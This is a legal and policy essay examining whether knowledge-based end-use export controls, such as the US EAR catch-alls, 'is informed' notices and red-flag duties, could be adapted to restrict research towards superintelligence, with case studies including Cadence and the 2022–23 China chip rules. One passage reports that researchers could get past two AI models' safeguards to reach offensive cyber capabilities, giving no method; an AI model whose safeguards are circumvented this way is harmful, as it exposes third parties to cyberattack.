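# Knowledge-Based End-Use Export Controls as a Model for Restricting Superintelligence Research

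## What a knowledge-based end-use control is, and why it might suit AI research

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the main rules for items with both civil and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Most of these rules apply because of what an item is, but some apply because of what the recipient will do with it. Export lawyers call the latter catch-all controls. Under them, an exporter can ship an ordinary item without permission until it knows, or the government tells it, that the item will be used for a prohibited purpose such as a weapons programme.

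The American catch-all controls date from the early 1990s and were aimed at missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a very different target. People who want to restrict work towards it usually want to leave other AI research alone. That is hard to do with a list of restricted techniques, because the same technique can improve a product and bring a far more powerful system closer. A rule based on the purpose of the work seems to avoid this problem.

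### One pump, three kinds of control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five kinds of fact that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. Rules based on different facts work differently, as the example of a hypothetical industrial pump shows.

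Under a list-based control, the exporter compares the pump with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of technical descriptions. If the pump matches an entry, the exporter looks up the destination on a chart of countries, and a mark in the relevant cell means the sale needs a licence. The buyer's intentions play no part at this stage, so a dairy and a nerve-gas plant in the same country are treated the same. If the pump matches no entry, it falls into a residual class called EAR99, and the list does not restrict its sale.

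An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. Tongele, Johnson and colleagues at BIS explain in their slides *EAR Part 744* that the bureau keeps an Entity List of parties it reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. If the buyer is on that list, the EAR99 pump may need a licence even if the buyer only wants it for canteen plumbing.

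Now suppose that neither the pump nor the buyer is on any list, but the exporter learns that the buyer will install the pump in a chemical weapons plant. The sale then needs a licence under an end-use control because of how the buyer plans to use the pump. Selling an identical pump to a customer who will use it for milk needs no licence.

BIS staff use "catch-all" slightly more broadly than this. Tongele and colleagues include licence requirements for specific end users as well as specific end uses, when the item's classification and destination alone would not require a licence. The narrower sense, which covers unlisted items headed for a prohibited end use, is the one that matters for AI research.

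### The parts of a catch-all

A catch-all has four parts: an item or activity, a prohibited end use, a trigger, and a licence requirement.

The weapons catch-alls deliberately cover every item subject to the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "item" to include commodities, software and technology. Some end-use rules are narrower. The rule on military end uses in China covers only certain items, including some machine tools and lasers, unless BIS gives notice that it covers others. Other rules restrict activities, so Americans may not support certain weapons work even when no controlled item is transferred.

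A knowledge-based control depends mostly on how its end use is defined, because an exporter cannot know that a sale serves a forbidden purpose unless that purpose has defined limits. In a set of named countries, the missile rule covers systems with a range of at least 300 kilometres and systems of indeterminate capability. The nuclear rule covers nuclear explosive activities and some others, but generally leaves out mining, milling and fusion reactors. Someone had to choose these limits when the rules were written.

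Either the exporter's state of mind or a notice from the government triggers the licence requirement. Two firms can make identical shipments to the same plant on the same day, but only the one that knows what the plant is for needs a licence.

Last, the rule requires a licence rather than imposing a flat ban, so an exporter can apply to BIS and BIS can approve the application. This may make little difference for weapons, since few applicants will get a licence to help build a missile. It could matter a good deal for research, because a laboratory with a difficult mixed project could apply for permission, and the government would see the project before the work went ahead.

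### What counts as knowledge

The EAR definition of knowledge is short, and each phrase has a separate function. It covers the variants "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe".

The definition of knowledge begins with actual knowledge, or "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur". For example, the buyer's engineer might tell the pump company that the pump is for a nerve-agent production line. Such cases are easy to judge but presumably rare.

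The definition also covers "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists, so the exporter need not be sure. The definition sets no percentage, but a mere possibility is not enough, since almost any pump could end up in a weapons plant.

The high probability can also concern a "future occurrence", so the rule can apply before the buyer has poured the concrete. A superintelligence rule would rely heavily on this phrase, and its reach would depend largely on which future event had to be probable. The weapons rules cover the *development* of a weapon as well as its production and use, so they apply to a supplier who knows that a customer is trying to develop a missile, even if the supplier thinks the missile will never fly. Under a similar rule, a researcher could "know" that a project was developing superintelligence while doubting that it would succeed, whereas a rule that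 covered only the finished system would not apply to that researcher.

Two further phrases describe conduct from which officials and courts can infer awareness. One is "conscious disregard" of known facts, as when the manager ships even though the drawings of the nerve-agent line are in the sales file. The other is "willful avoidance of facts", as when the manager tells the sales staff never to ask what a pump is for. Both are evidence that the exporter was aware of the high probability all along, not separate kinds of knowledge.

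This wording has been in the EAR since 1996, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, and US anti-bribery law uses the same "high probability" test for payments through middlemen. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the words "high probability", but the text in force in August 2026 still has the old language. The test therefore remains what the particular exporter was aware of, and an exporter who was merely careless can argue that it lacked knowledge. However, the definition also lists "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, which sounds more like the standard BIS proposed.

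### Red flags and government notices

Customers rarely admit to an exporter that they plan a prohibited use. More often, the exporter notices something odd about the order, which BIS calls a red flag. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a buyer who requests 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. Others are a buyer who declines installation that is included in the price, or who offers cash for an expensive item that firms normally finance.

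Without a red flag, the exporter may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate. If information the firm receives raises a red flag, the exporter must ask about it. If there is a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the exporter should either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. An exporter who ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge". BIS also warns firms against "self-blinding", its term for cutting off the normal flow of information, and that what one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

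Most of these flags depend on a mismatch, which may be rare in AI. A laboratory pursuing superintelligence would buy much the same chips and hire much the same people as one building a better coding assistant, so a chip seller or cloud provider would have little to notice. The pump company has to guess at a stranger's plans, but a laboratory has its own proposals, budgets and internal memos, and should know what it is trying to build.

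The government can also give an exporter the relevant knowledge directly. In an "is informed" notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells the exporter that a transaction needs a licence, and the requirement applies from then on, whatever the exporter believed before. The notice can be a letter to one firm or a public announcement. If the goods are already on their way, the exporter may not take the transaction any further without a licence. A letter takes effect at once, Lawfare notes, without the usual step of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Nvidia, the chip designer, received such letters about sales to China in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

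In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this tool on AI models. On 12 June it sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another US company had already told officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and reach their offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners. The restrictions ended on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

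Commerce acted very quickly, but its action is a troubling example of end-use control. It relied partly on a statutory power over emerging technologies and partly on an EAR section about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including China and Russia. Yet the licence requirement covered every foreign person, whatever the country or use, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, says Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and questions whether answering a user's prompt is an export at all. Members of Congress asked Commerce for its factual basis in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

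Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says the problem is a missing standard. The government already tests advanced models before release, but it has published nothing that links a given finding to a given restriction. The same problem applies to any superintelligence rule that lets officials impose restrictions by notice. If officials can stretch a notice about one end use to cover all uses, they have in effect used a letter to add the item to a control list.

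### Dual-purpose research

Export lawyers call items with both civil and military applications "dual-use." The difficulty in AI is instead dual-purpose research, whose results improve ordinary products and also bring superintelligence closer.

Much mainstream AI research can serve both ordinary products and the development of more capable AI. If a team finds a way to train a model to the same standard with half the computing, a firm that runs a customer-service chatbot can use it to save money, and a firm trying to build the most capable system possible can use it to afford a bigger one. AI agents that write and test code also have both uses. Companies sell them as office software, and AI developers use them to speed up their own research.

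The pump analogy fits AI research imperfectly because a training method can be used for harmless and dangerous work at the same time. Pumps have many uses, but end-use controls work well for them because each pump is shipped to one plant, and a pump installed in a dairy is not making nerve agent. Research results often have several uses, including some that nobody had in mind when the work began.

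### What the model offers

Even so, a catch-all rule is attractive because it can cover any item, so its drafters don't have to specify which chips, models or methods it applies to. Drafters of a list-based rule for AI do have to specify them, and they often use a compute threshold, a limit stated as the number of operations used to train a model. Someone has to choose that number, defend it and keep revising it.

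The rule would also cover methods that nobody has invented yet. If a laboratory found a way to build superintelligence with a hundredth of the computing power, a compute threshold set for the older method would miss it. A purpose-based rule would cover the new method from the start, provided the laboratory knew it led to superintelligence.

A knowledge-based end-use control leaves other uses unrestricted. A hospital group training a model to read scans would not need a licence or have to count operations, just as the dairy does not have to explain why it is buying a pump. This is probably the strongest selling point for anyone who fears that limits on superintelligence will turn into limits on AI in general.

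American experience does not show that lists for AI are unworkable. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed controls on model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, but Commerce never enforced it, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The administration's stated objection, that the rule "stifled American innovation", was about policy and is little evidence of whether officials can define an AI model well enough to list it.

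The drafter of a catch-all control avoids defining the item but must define the end use instead. Superintelligence has no agreed measure comparable to a missile's range in kilometres, and two honest researchers could disagree over "greatly outperforms" or "nearly all". If they cannot tell whether a project falls within the end use, asking what they knew about it will not help much. Because the control depends on knowledge, it also gives people a reason to stop writing down what their work is for. Existing controls address this through the concept of wilful avoidance, but that was designed for sales managers who would not ask questions. It does not cover a scientist who sincerely has no view about where a line of research leads.

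### The case for using existing powers

In 2023, Emily S. Weinstein and Kevin Wolf made the best-known argument for applying catch-all controls to AI, in a piece for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They observed that debate about AI and export controls had concentrated on lists of items and companies and had neglected the "third leg" of the system, catch-all controls, which compliance lawyers knew well but think tanks seldom discussed.

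In one worked example, a foreign company is about to send a US-origin AI model to a customer in another country. The model is on no control list, but BIS suspects that the customer could use it to develop a missile. BIS tells the company that the transfer needs a licence, and would then probably refuse to grant one. This requires no new law and no definition of a dangerous model.

Weinstein and Wolf discussed what to do when officials cannot set clear technical thresholds for AI systems of concern. They recommended using a power Congress gave BIS in December 2022 to control what Americans do in support of foreign military, security or intelligence services. That power can apply even when the AI involved is open source or too widespread to control as an item. In July 2024 BIS proposed rules to use it and received about 70 comments, many of them about how far the controls should reach. So the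 claim that catch-alls can stand in for technical thresholds rests more on controls over people's conduct than on the older rules about shipments.

In all these examples, AI is the item being shipped or used, and the prohibited end use is a weapon or an intelligence service. Under a superintelligence rule, the AI would instead be the end use, and the items would be chips, data, code and research findings. Weinstein and Wolf mention worries about human extinction at the outset, but the powers they describe would not cover a company that built superintelligence for commercial reasons and kept it away from weapons makers.

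They acknowledge other gaps. Existing controls do not cover AI development when the developers do not know, and BIS has not told them, that it could support a weapon of mass destruction. The controls also do not cover foreigners abroad working with foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction, or activity that takes place wholly inside the United States with no foreign person involved.

The domestic gap is the most serious for superintelligence, because several of the leading developers are American. Export controls do reach some activity inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's home country, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees. But these rules only restrict who may see the work, so a team of US citizens in California could carry on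 as before. To restrict that team's work, Congress would have to enact the four-part structure as domestic law, without the border crossing on which export controls depend.

No published proposal appears to expressly make work towards superintelligence a prohibited end use with knowledge as the trigger. Draft bans on superintelligence exist, but they define it in different ways. The closest measure in force is a November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), though the resemblance is partly a matter of wording. The rule restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. One stated aim is to keep those companies from training "advanced SI models", where SI stands for super intelligence. The Bureau's press release for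 the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the same label for chips and servers without defining it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) classifies the new requirement as an end-use control, but the requirement depends largely on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power the data centre supplies, and not at all on how capable the customer's model might become. The rule sorts AI work by purpose only in its exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

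## The US weapons rules and how knowledge is proved

### Ordinary goods in weapons programmes

By the 1970s the United States had one of the broadest export control systems in the world, but foreign weapons programmes could buy common goods that needed no licence. In *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech he gave as a Commerce Department official, Nilsson (2000) dates the first American catch-all control, which covered only nuclear uses, to the early 1980s.

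As the Cold War wound down, the US government took many goods off its control lists, and the number of licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. Before and during the Gulf War, American officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Listing all such goods would have brought back much of the paperwork the government had just removed, mostly for buyers who had nothing to do with weapons.

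The White House (1990) announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990. Under its new catch-all, exporters would need licences for goods that might contribute to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons, as they already did for nuclear weapons. US citizens who knowingly helped such programmes would face penalties, which is the origin of today's US-person control. The initiative also lengthened the control list by placing 50 chemicals under worldwide control.

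Exporters soon complained that they did not know which customers and projects worried the government. According to Nilsson, Commerce created the "is informed" process in response to their requests for guidance. The notice Anthropic received in June 2026 came through this process.

### Sections 744.2 to 744.4

The three weapons rules differ in how they mark off the prohibited activity, and some of the differences bear directly on dual-purpose research.

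Section 744.2, titled *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), covers direct and indirect use in nuclear explosive activities, including "research on" a nuclear device as well as building one. It also covers work at reactors and fuel facilities outside the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system. It exempts exports to a list of mostly allied countries.

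The section is stricter about a few kinds of plant, including those that reprocess spent fuel, produce heavy water or separate isotopes. An exporter that knows its goods are for one of these plants needs a licence even if the plant is open to inspectors and its owner only wants to generate electricity. This is presumably because an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material with much the same machines, so officials can learn little from the owner's stated purpose.

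This is the closest parallel in the weapons rules to the problem of dual-purpose research, and the drafters handled it by naming the facility regardless of its purpose. A superintelligence rule could likewise name certain kinds of project, such as building AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. But someone would then have to define those projects, and a large part of the catch-all's appeal was that it avoided that sort of work.

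Section 744.3, the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its item will help to make or maintain a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in any of 22 countries and territories, including China, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. The same rule applies to rockets and drones of any range, anywhere in the world, that will deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, with a narrow exception for the nuclear forces of NATO members.

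The section also covers exporters with only partial knowledge. A company that knows its item is for a rocket or drone in one of those 22 places must apply for a licence even if it cannot determine the rocket or drone's range. Uncertainty normally helps an exporter under a knowledge-based rule, but here it counts against the exporter. A similar clause could require a licence from a developer that knew it was training a very powerful model but could not say how capable the model would be. The missile clause works because an exporter can recognise a rocket without knowing its range. AI has no obvious equivalent, and "a very powerful model" would need a definition.

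Section 744.4, which covers chemical and biological weapons, has applied to every destination since BIS's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) widened it. The current text, in BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, also covers whole plants for making certain precursor chemicals, except in countries that belong to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on such exports. Under this section and the missile rule, BIS will refuse a licence if it concludes that the export would make a material contribution to the weapons in question.

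These sections take effect through the EAR's ten general prohibitions. General Prohibition Five, in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, forbids anyone to knowingly export an item to a prohibited end use without a licence. General Prohibition Ten also covers people further along the chain, forbidding anyone to sell, finance, store, transport or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. In a superintelligence rule, a similar clause could apply to a cloud provider or an investor who knew that a laboratory was working without a required licence, but it would not apply to one who merely thought the laboratory's work was dangerous.

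### One oven, from enquiry to licence decision

Suppose a company in Ohio makes large industrial ovens, which aren't on any control list. A trading firm in the United Arab Emirates asks to buy one for curing carbon-fibre parts. BIS has not listed the trading firm, and boatbuilders and bicycle makers also cure carbon fibre. At this point the Ohio company can ship the oven without a licence.

The buyer then turns down the installation and training included in the price. This is a red flag, so the company has to ask about it, but it still does not need a licence. The buyer says it is reselling the oven to a local factory that builds drones and has its own engineers. That explains the refusal, but the company now knows the oven will help make drones in a country to which the missile rule applies.

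The next test is range. If the factory's documents show convincingly that it makes survey drones with a range of 60 kilometres, and nothing suggests that they will carry weapons of mass destruction, the company can go ahead. If the brochure advertises a range of 500 kilometres, the company needs a licence. It also needs one if the factory will not state the range and the company cannot find it out another way.

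The company must get a licence once it learns that its oven will help to make long-range drones, or learns that the oven is for drones and cannot establish their range. The oven, the price and the destination have not changed since the enquiry. An "is informed" letter from BIS could have imposed the duty earlier.

The company then applies to BIS, which passes the application to other departments, most often Defense, Energy and State. Nilsson says the intelligence agencies also take part in many cases. Officials consider how much the oven would add to the aircraft programme, what the country wants such aircraft for, and what assurances the buyer has offered. They may approve the sale if they decide the contribution would not be material.

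The rule depends on what the exporter knows "at the time of export". If the Ohio company had learned about the 500-kilometre drones a month after delivery, the original sale would have been lawful, but the company would need a licence to send a replacement heating element. Research findings seldom require follow-up shipments, so once a laboratory has published a method, the authorities have nothing further to license, even if someone later discovers who is using it.

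### Knowledge, wilfulness and penalties

Whether a company needs a licence depends on its knowledge of the facts. If it ships without a required licence, it can be criminally convicted only if it also acted "willfully". Courts in export cases generally take this to mean that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know which regulation it broke.

A sales manager might know that the drones fly 500 kilometres but believe that unlisted goods never need a licence. The company would still violate the missile rule by selling them, because it knew their range. Prosecutors would struggle to convict the manager, because they would have to prove that the manager knew the sale was illegal.

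BIS could still fine the company. In its enforcement guide *Don't Let This Happen to You!*, BIS (2024) points out that it can impose administrative penalties without wilful intent, so it can bring these cases in far more situations than prosecutors can bring criminal ones. It must still show knowledge under a weapons catch-all, because an exporter without knowledge or a notice did not need a licence. The weapons rules used to read "know or have reason to know". According to a footnote in BIS's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, shortening this to "know" did not reduce anyone's responsibilities.

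Each violation carries a maximum criminal penalty of a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison, according to BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $374,474 (from the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure would normally have risen in 2026, but a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data, and the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts in its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

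BIS can also bar a company from exporting anything subject to the EAR, which may deter a manufacturer more than a fine. Neither sanction would work well against research done inside the United States. A laboratory that never exports would lose little from an export ban. An internal research project has no sale price to double, which leaves the fixed fine of $374,474, a trivial amount compared with the cost of training a leading model.

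### How investigators proved knowledge at Cadence

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells chip-design software and hardware, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its admissions, summarised in *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), show in unusual detail how knowledge is proved.

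The customer was the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. BIS had put it on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) records at least 59 exports, and Kharon, a research firm, reports sales of $45.3 million.

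Much of the evidence was in the company's own emails. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer told staff that sales to the university would now need licences. Three months later the head of sales in China asked colleagues to use the customer's alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2016 an employee's presentation at a sales meeting covered the listing and the suspected nuclear simulations. Staff also installed equipment on the university's campus, so they almost certainly knew where it was going. In 2019 one employee told another to recall an email about customers, and the corrected version left out a reference to the Chinese military.

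The attempts to hide the customer's identity became some of the best evidence that staff knew it. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary also concealed the true customer from the company's compliance staff, but the company was still criminally charged. An AI laboratory that ordered its researchers to stop writing the word "superintelligence" would risk creating the same kind of evidence against itself.

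Cadence agreed to nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and over $95 million in civil penalties. Each agency credited part of what the company paid the other, so the total was about $140.6 million. The criminal part is far above $1 million, probably because federal law also allows a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime. Twice $45.3 million, less the prosecutors' 20 per cent reduction, is about $72.5 million, and forfeiture of the $45.3 million would bring the criminal total to just under $118 million.

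The case concerned a listed end user, so prosecutors had to show that Cadence's staff knew who the customer was, but did not have to show what the university would design with the tools. One part of the case went slightly beyond the list. In October 2020 Cadence let the alias transfer its contracts to Phytium, a closely connected chip company that BIS did not list until April 2021. Cadence already knew at the time of the transfer that tools supplied under those contracts had gone to the university unlawfully, and allowing the transfer with that knowledge is the sort of conduct that General Prohibition Ten forbids. But the earlier violation still depended on the university's listing.

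### Cases that turn on end use

Other recent cases also involve listed customers, even when the goods are ordinary. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian manufacturer that sold about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List and accepted a suspended penalty of $1.7 million. In 2018 FedEx agreed to pay $500,000 for carrying about $58,000 worth of aircraft parts and microscope-making equipment to two listed organisations, one of them a Pakistani nuclear institute.

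An older case comes closer to resting on end use alone. In July 1998 a Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to exporting computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and was fined $8.5 million. BIS did not add the laboratory to the Entity List until June 1997, after the sales, so the charge depended on what the company had reason to believe about the laboratory's work. Purpose was easy to establish, however, because Arzamas-16 was known for designing nuclear weapons. The computers were also not a perfect example of ordinary items, because they were powerful machines of a kind that the control list covered in some circumstances.

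Usama Hamade told American suppliers that he wanted drone parts for watching wildlife and catching poachers in South Africa, then sent the parts to Hezbollah in Lebanon. He received 42 months in prison in 2020. Some of the parts were on control lists, so prosecutors did not have to rely on end use alone in this case either.

Cases that rest only on end use are probably uncommon because officials have easier options. If a part is on a control list or the customer is on the Entity List, officials do not have to argue about what anyone meant to do with the part. When they discover a worrying customer, they can add it to the Entity List and avoid that argument in later cases. A superintelligence rule would probably develop the same way, towards a published list of laboratories or projects that need a licence.

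### The European version

EU law distinguishes states of mind that the US definition combines. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) covers unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them, for some military uses in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for unlawfully exported military goods.

An exporter needs an authorisation if the national authority informs it that its items are or may be intended for one of these uses. An exporter that is "aware" of such a use without having heard from the authority must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. An exporter that has "grounds for suspecting" such a use has no duty under the EU rule, but each member state may pass a law requiring an authorisation in that case too.

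The EU system differs from the American one mainly when an exporter works out the end use for itself. In the United States, that knowledge directly creates a licence requirement, while in the EU the exporter must tell the authority, which decides whether a licence is required. The EU regulation does not define "aware", but the European Commission's 2024 guidance on a parallel rule for surveillance technology treats awareness as positive knowledge of the intended misuse. That looks narrower than the American test, under which awareness of a high probability is enough.

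The European approach may suit research better. Scientists often disagree about where a line of work is heading, so it seems more reasonable to ask them to report a project than to expect them to decide correctly, at the risk of prosecution, whether it needs a licence. But the authority would need enough technical staff to answer the notifications. Otherwise they would pile up and delay research that nobody had decided to restrict.

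### How often governments use these powers

Official figures on catch-alls are scarce. In its annual report for 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), as BIS was called until 2002, said it had been active in reporting catch-all refusals to partner countries. The passage, which is about exports to suspect nuclear customers, gives no number.

BIS does publish totals for all its controls together. It reports that in fiscal year 2023 its investigations led to 67 convictions, and that it completed 147 administrative matters with about $303 million in civil penalties. Nearly all of that money came from a $300 million settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate over sales to Huawei, another company on the Entity List. Even if BIS broke these totals down by rule, they would be a poor measure of the catch-alls. When an exporter becomes suspicious and drops a sale, the rule has worked as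 intended, but there may be no application, refusal or conviction to count.

The costs are hard to measure too. Nilsson acknowledged that the controls had at times burdened both government and industry, but gave no estimate.

### Why the rules can work for common goods

More than 95 per cent of American exports are unlisted items, according to Nilsson, and nearly all of them go to people who have no connection with weapons. A catch-all can leave those sales alone because a weapons programme has its own sites, staff and suppliers, so an exporter can in principle tell it apart from a dairy or a boatyard. Once someone has identified the customer, it hardly matters how ordinary the goods are.

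Exporters do not have to identify these customers alone. The company in Ohio cannot see inside a factory in the Emirates, but an intelligence agency may know what the factory makes. An intelligence division at BIS checks the foreign parties named in licence applications, using information from across the government. BIS officers also visit customers before and after shipments, and completed 1,509 of these checks in 62 countries in fiscal year 2023. Officials can then share what they learn with exporters through notices and the Entity List.

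A company working towards superintelligence would be easy to find, since the leading developers are famous, but officials would still have to distinguish the prohibited work from its commercial research. Visits to customers and reports from foreign intelligence would help little with an American laboratory. Officials would need information from the laboratory's records and staff, or from inspectors with a legal right to enter.

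## The 2022 chip rules for China

Under a policy known as military-civil fusion, the Chinese government was joining civilian companies and universities to its defence sector. American officials came to think that, as a result, exporters could no longer tell military customers from civilian ones in much of China's technology industry. A chip bought for a video app can also run missile simulations, and one company may do both. Over about fifteen years, the US responded by relying less and less on what exporters knew about a customer's purpose.

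### The military end-use rule

The first attempt was section 744.21, the military end-use rule. Since June 2007, it has required exporters to get a licence for certain items they know are for military use in China. Most of these items need no licence for an ordinary Chinese customer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), the section covers every item subject to the EAR for military uses in Russia and Belarus, but still only listed items for China.

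In April 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the China rule. The EAR defines "use" as a combination of six activities: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. An exporter whose test equipment would only help to repair a military radar could therefore argue that this was not "use". After the change, any one of the six activities was enough, and the rule also covered an item that "supports or contributes to" one of them. BIS also added 17 entries to the list of items, in fields such as electronics, telecommunications and lasers, and adopted a presumption that it would refuse licences.

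The most important change was to cover military end users in China as well as military end uses. Until then an exporter could sell a listed item to the Chinese navy if the item had no military use. After the change, the sale was restricted because the buyer was the navy. The definition of a military end user also includes organisations that support military end uses, and the law firm Covington warned in *BIS Tightens Export Controls* (2020) that many Chinese entities might therefore qualify. If a civilian electronics firm did some work for the army, an exporter might need a licence to sell it equipment for its television factory.

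BIS was receiving only two or three licence applications a year for military end uses in China and for military end uses and users in Russia and Venezuela, and thought this was because applicants expected a refusal. That is plausible, but the number would also be this low if exporters failed to recognise military customers and shipped without applying.

On the same day BIS abolished a licence exception that had let exporters send some listed items to China and other countries of security concern without applying for a licence, provided the customer and the use were civilian. Officials would now review those sales in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) attributes the change to the merging of civilian and military technology, which made it harder for industry to determine that a sale would not serve the military. BIS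 cited export records, the published strategies of the countries concerned, and enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers had diverted goods to military users.

### The October 2022 rule

In late August 2022 the US government sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter requiring licences to sell its A100 and H100 data-centre chips to China. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of military end use. But the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100's performance, so the government was already using an end-use power to impose a performance threshold.

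Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a threshold into the regulations. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explained that the older controls on Americans who help weapons programmes generally applied only if those Americans knew what they were contributing to, and that military-civil fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". The new rule would therefore require a licence for certain work on advanced chips even when the person doing it could not determine the precise end use.

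The rule combined a list-based control on powerful chips and some chip-making equipment, a new end-use control in section 744.23, and a new US-person control in section 744.6. It also brought more foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction. BIS forecast about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them from the new chip and computer listings. It forecast five from the supercomputer end-use rule, 25 from the end-use rule for chip factories and five from the US-person control.

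### Chips built to fall below the limits

The original chip threshold had two parts, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. The first was a processing score, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip could perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it was working on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992.

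The second part was the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, which the A100 reached exactly. This rate matters because developers train large AI models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly share results.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence under the new listing. Nvidia also made a similar version of the faster H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could legally sell both chips to China until BIS changed the rule, which took a year.

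The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that change by saying officials had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revised rule dropped the data-transfer test, as Baker McKenzie notes, so slowing a chip's connection no longer helped it avoid the controls. The rule also replaced the processing score with a more carefully defined version called total processing performance. Companies had complained that the first rule did not define "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition.

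The revision added a measure called performance density, which is roughly total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could split an A100-like design into three smaller chips, each scoring 1,664, far below 4,800, and sell them together. Each chip would have about a third of the A100's area, so its density would match the A100's, at about 6.0. That is above the new density limit of 5.92, so the small chips would need licences.

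| Rule | Chips covered |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing score of at least 4,800 and data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second |
| October 2023, upper tier | Total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| October 2023, lower tier | Total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

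BIS brought purpose back into the rule in a limited way. Chips below 4,800 are exempt if their makers do not design or market them for data centres, which protects many gaming chips. An exporter can check a product's design and advertising much more easily than a buyer's intentions. BIS also created a licence exception for lower-tier chips and the most powerful gaming chips. To use it, an exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China and waits up to 25 days for an answer. The exception does not cover military end uses or end users, so the exporter still has to ask who the customer is and what the chips are for.

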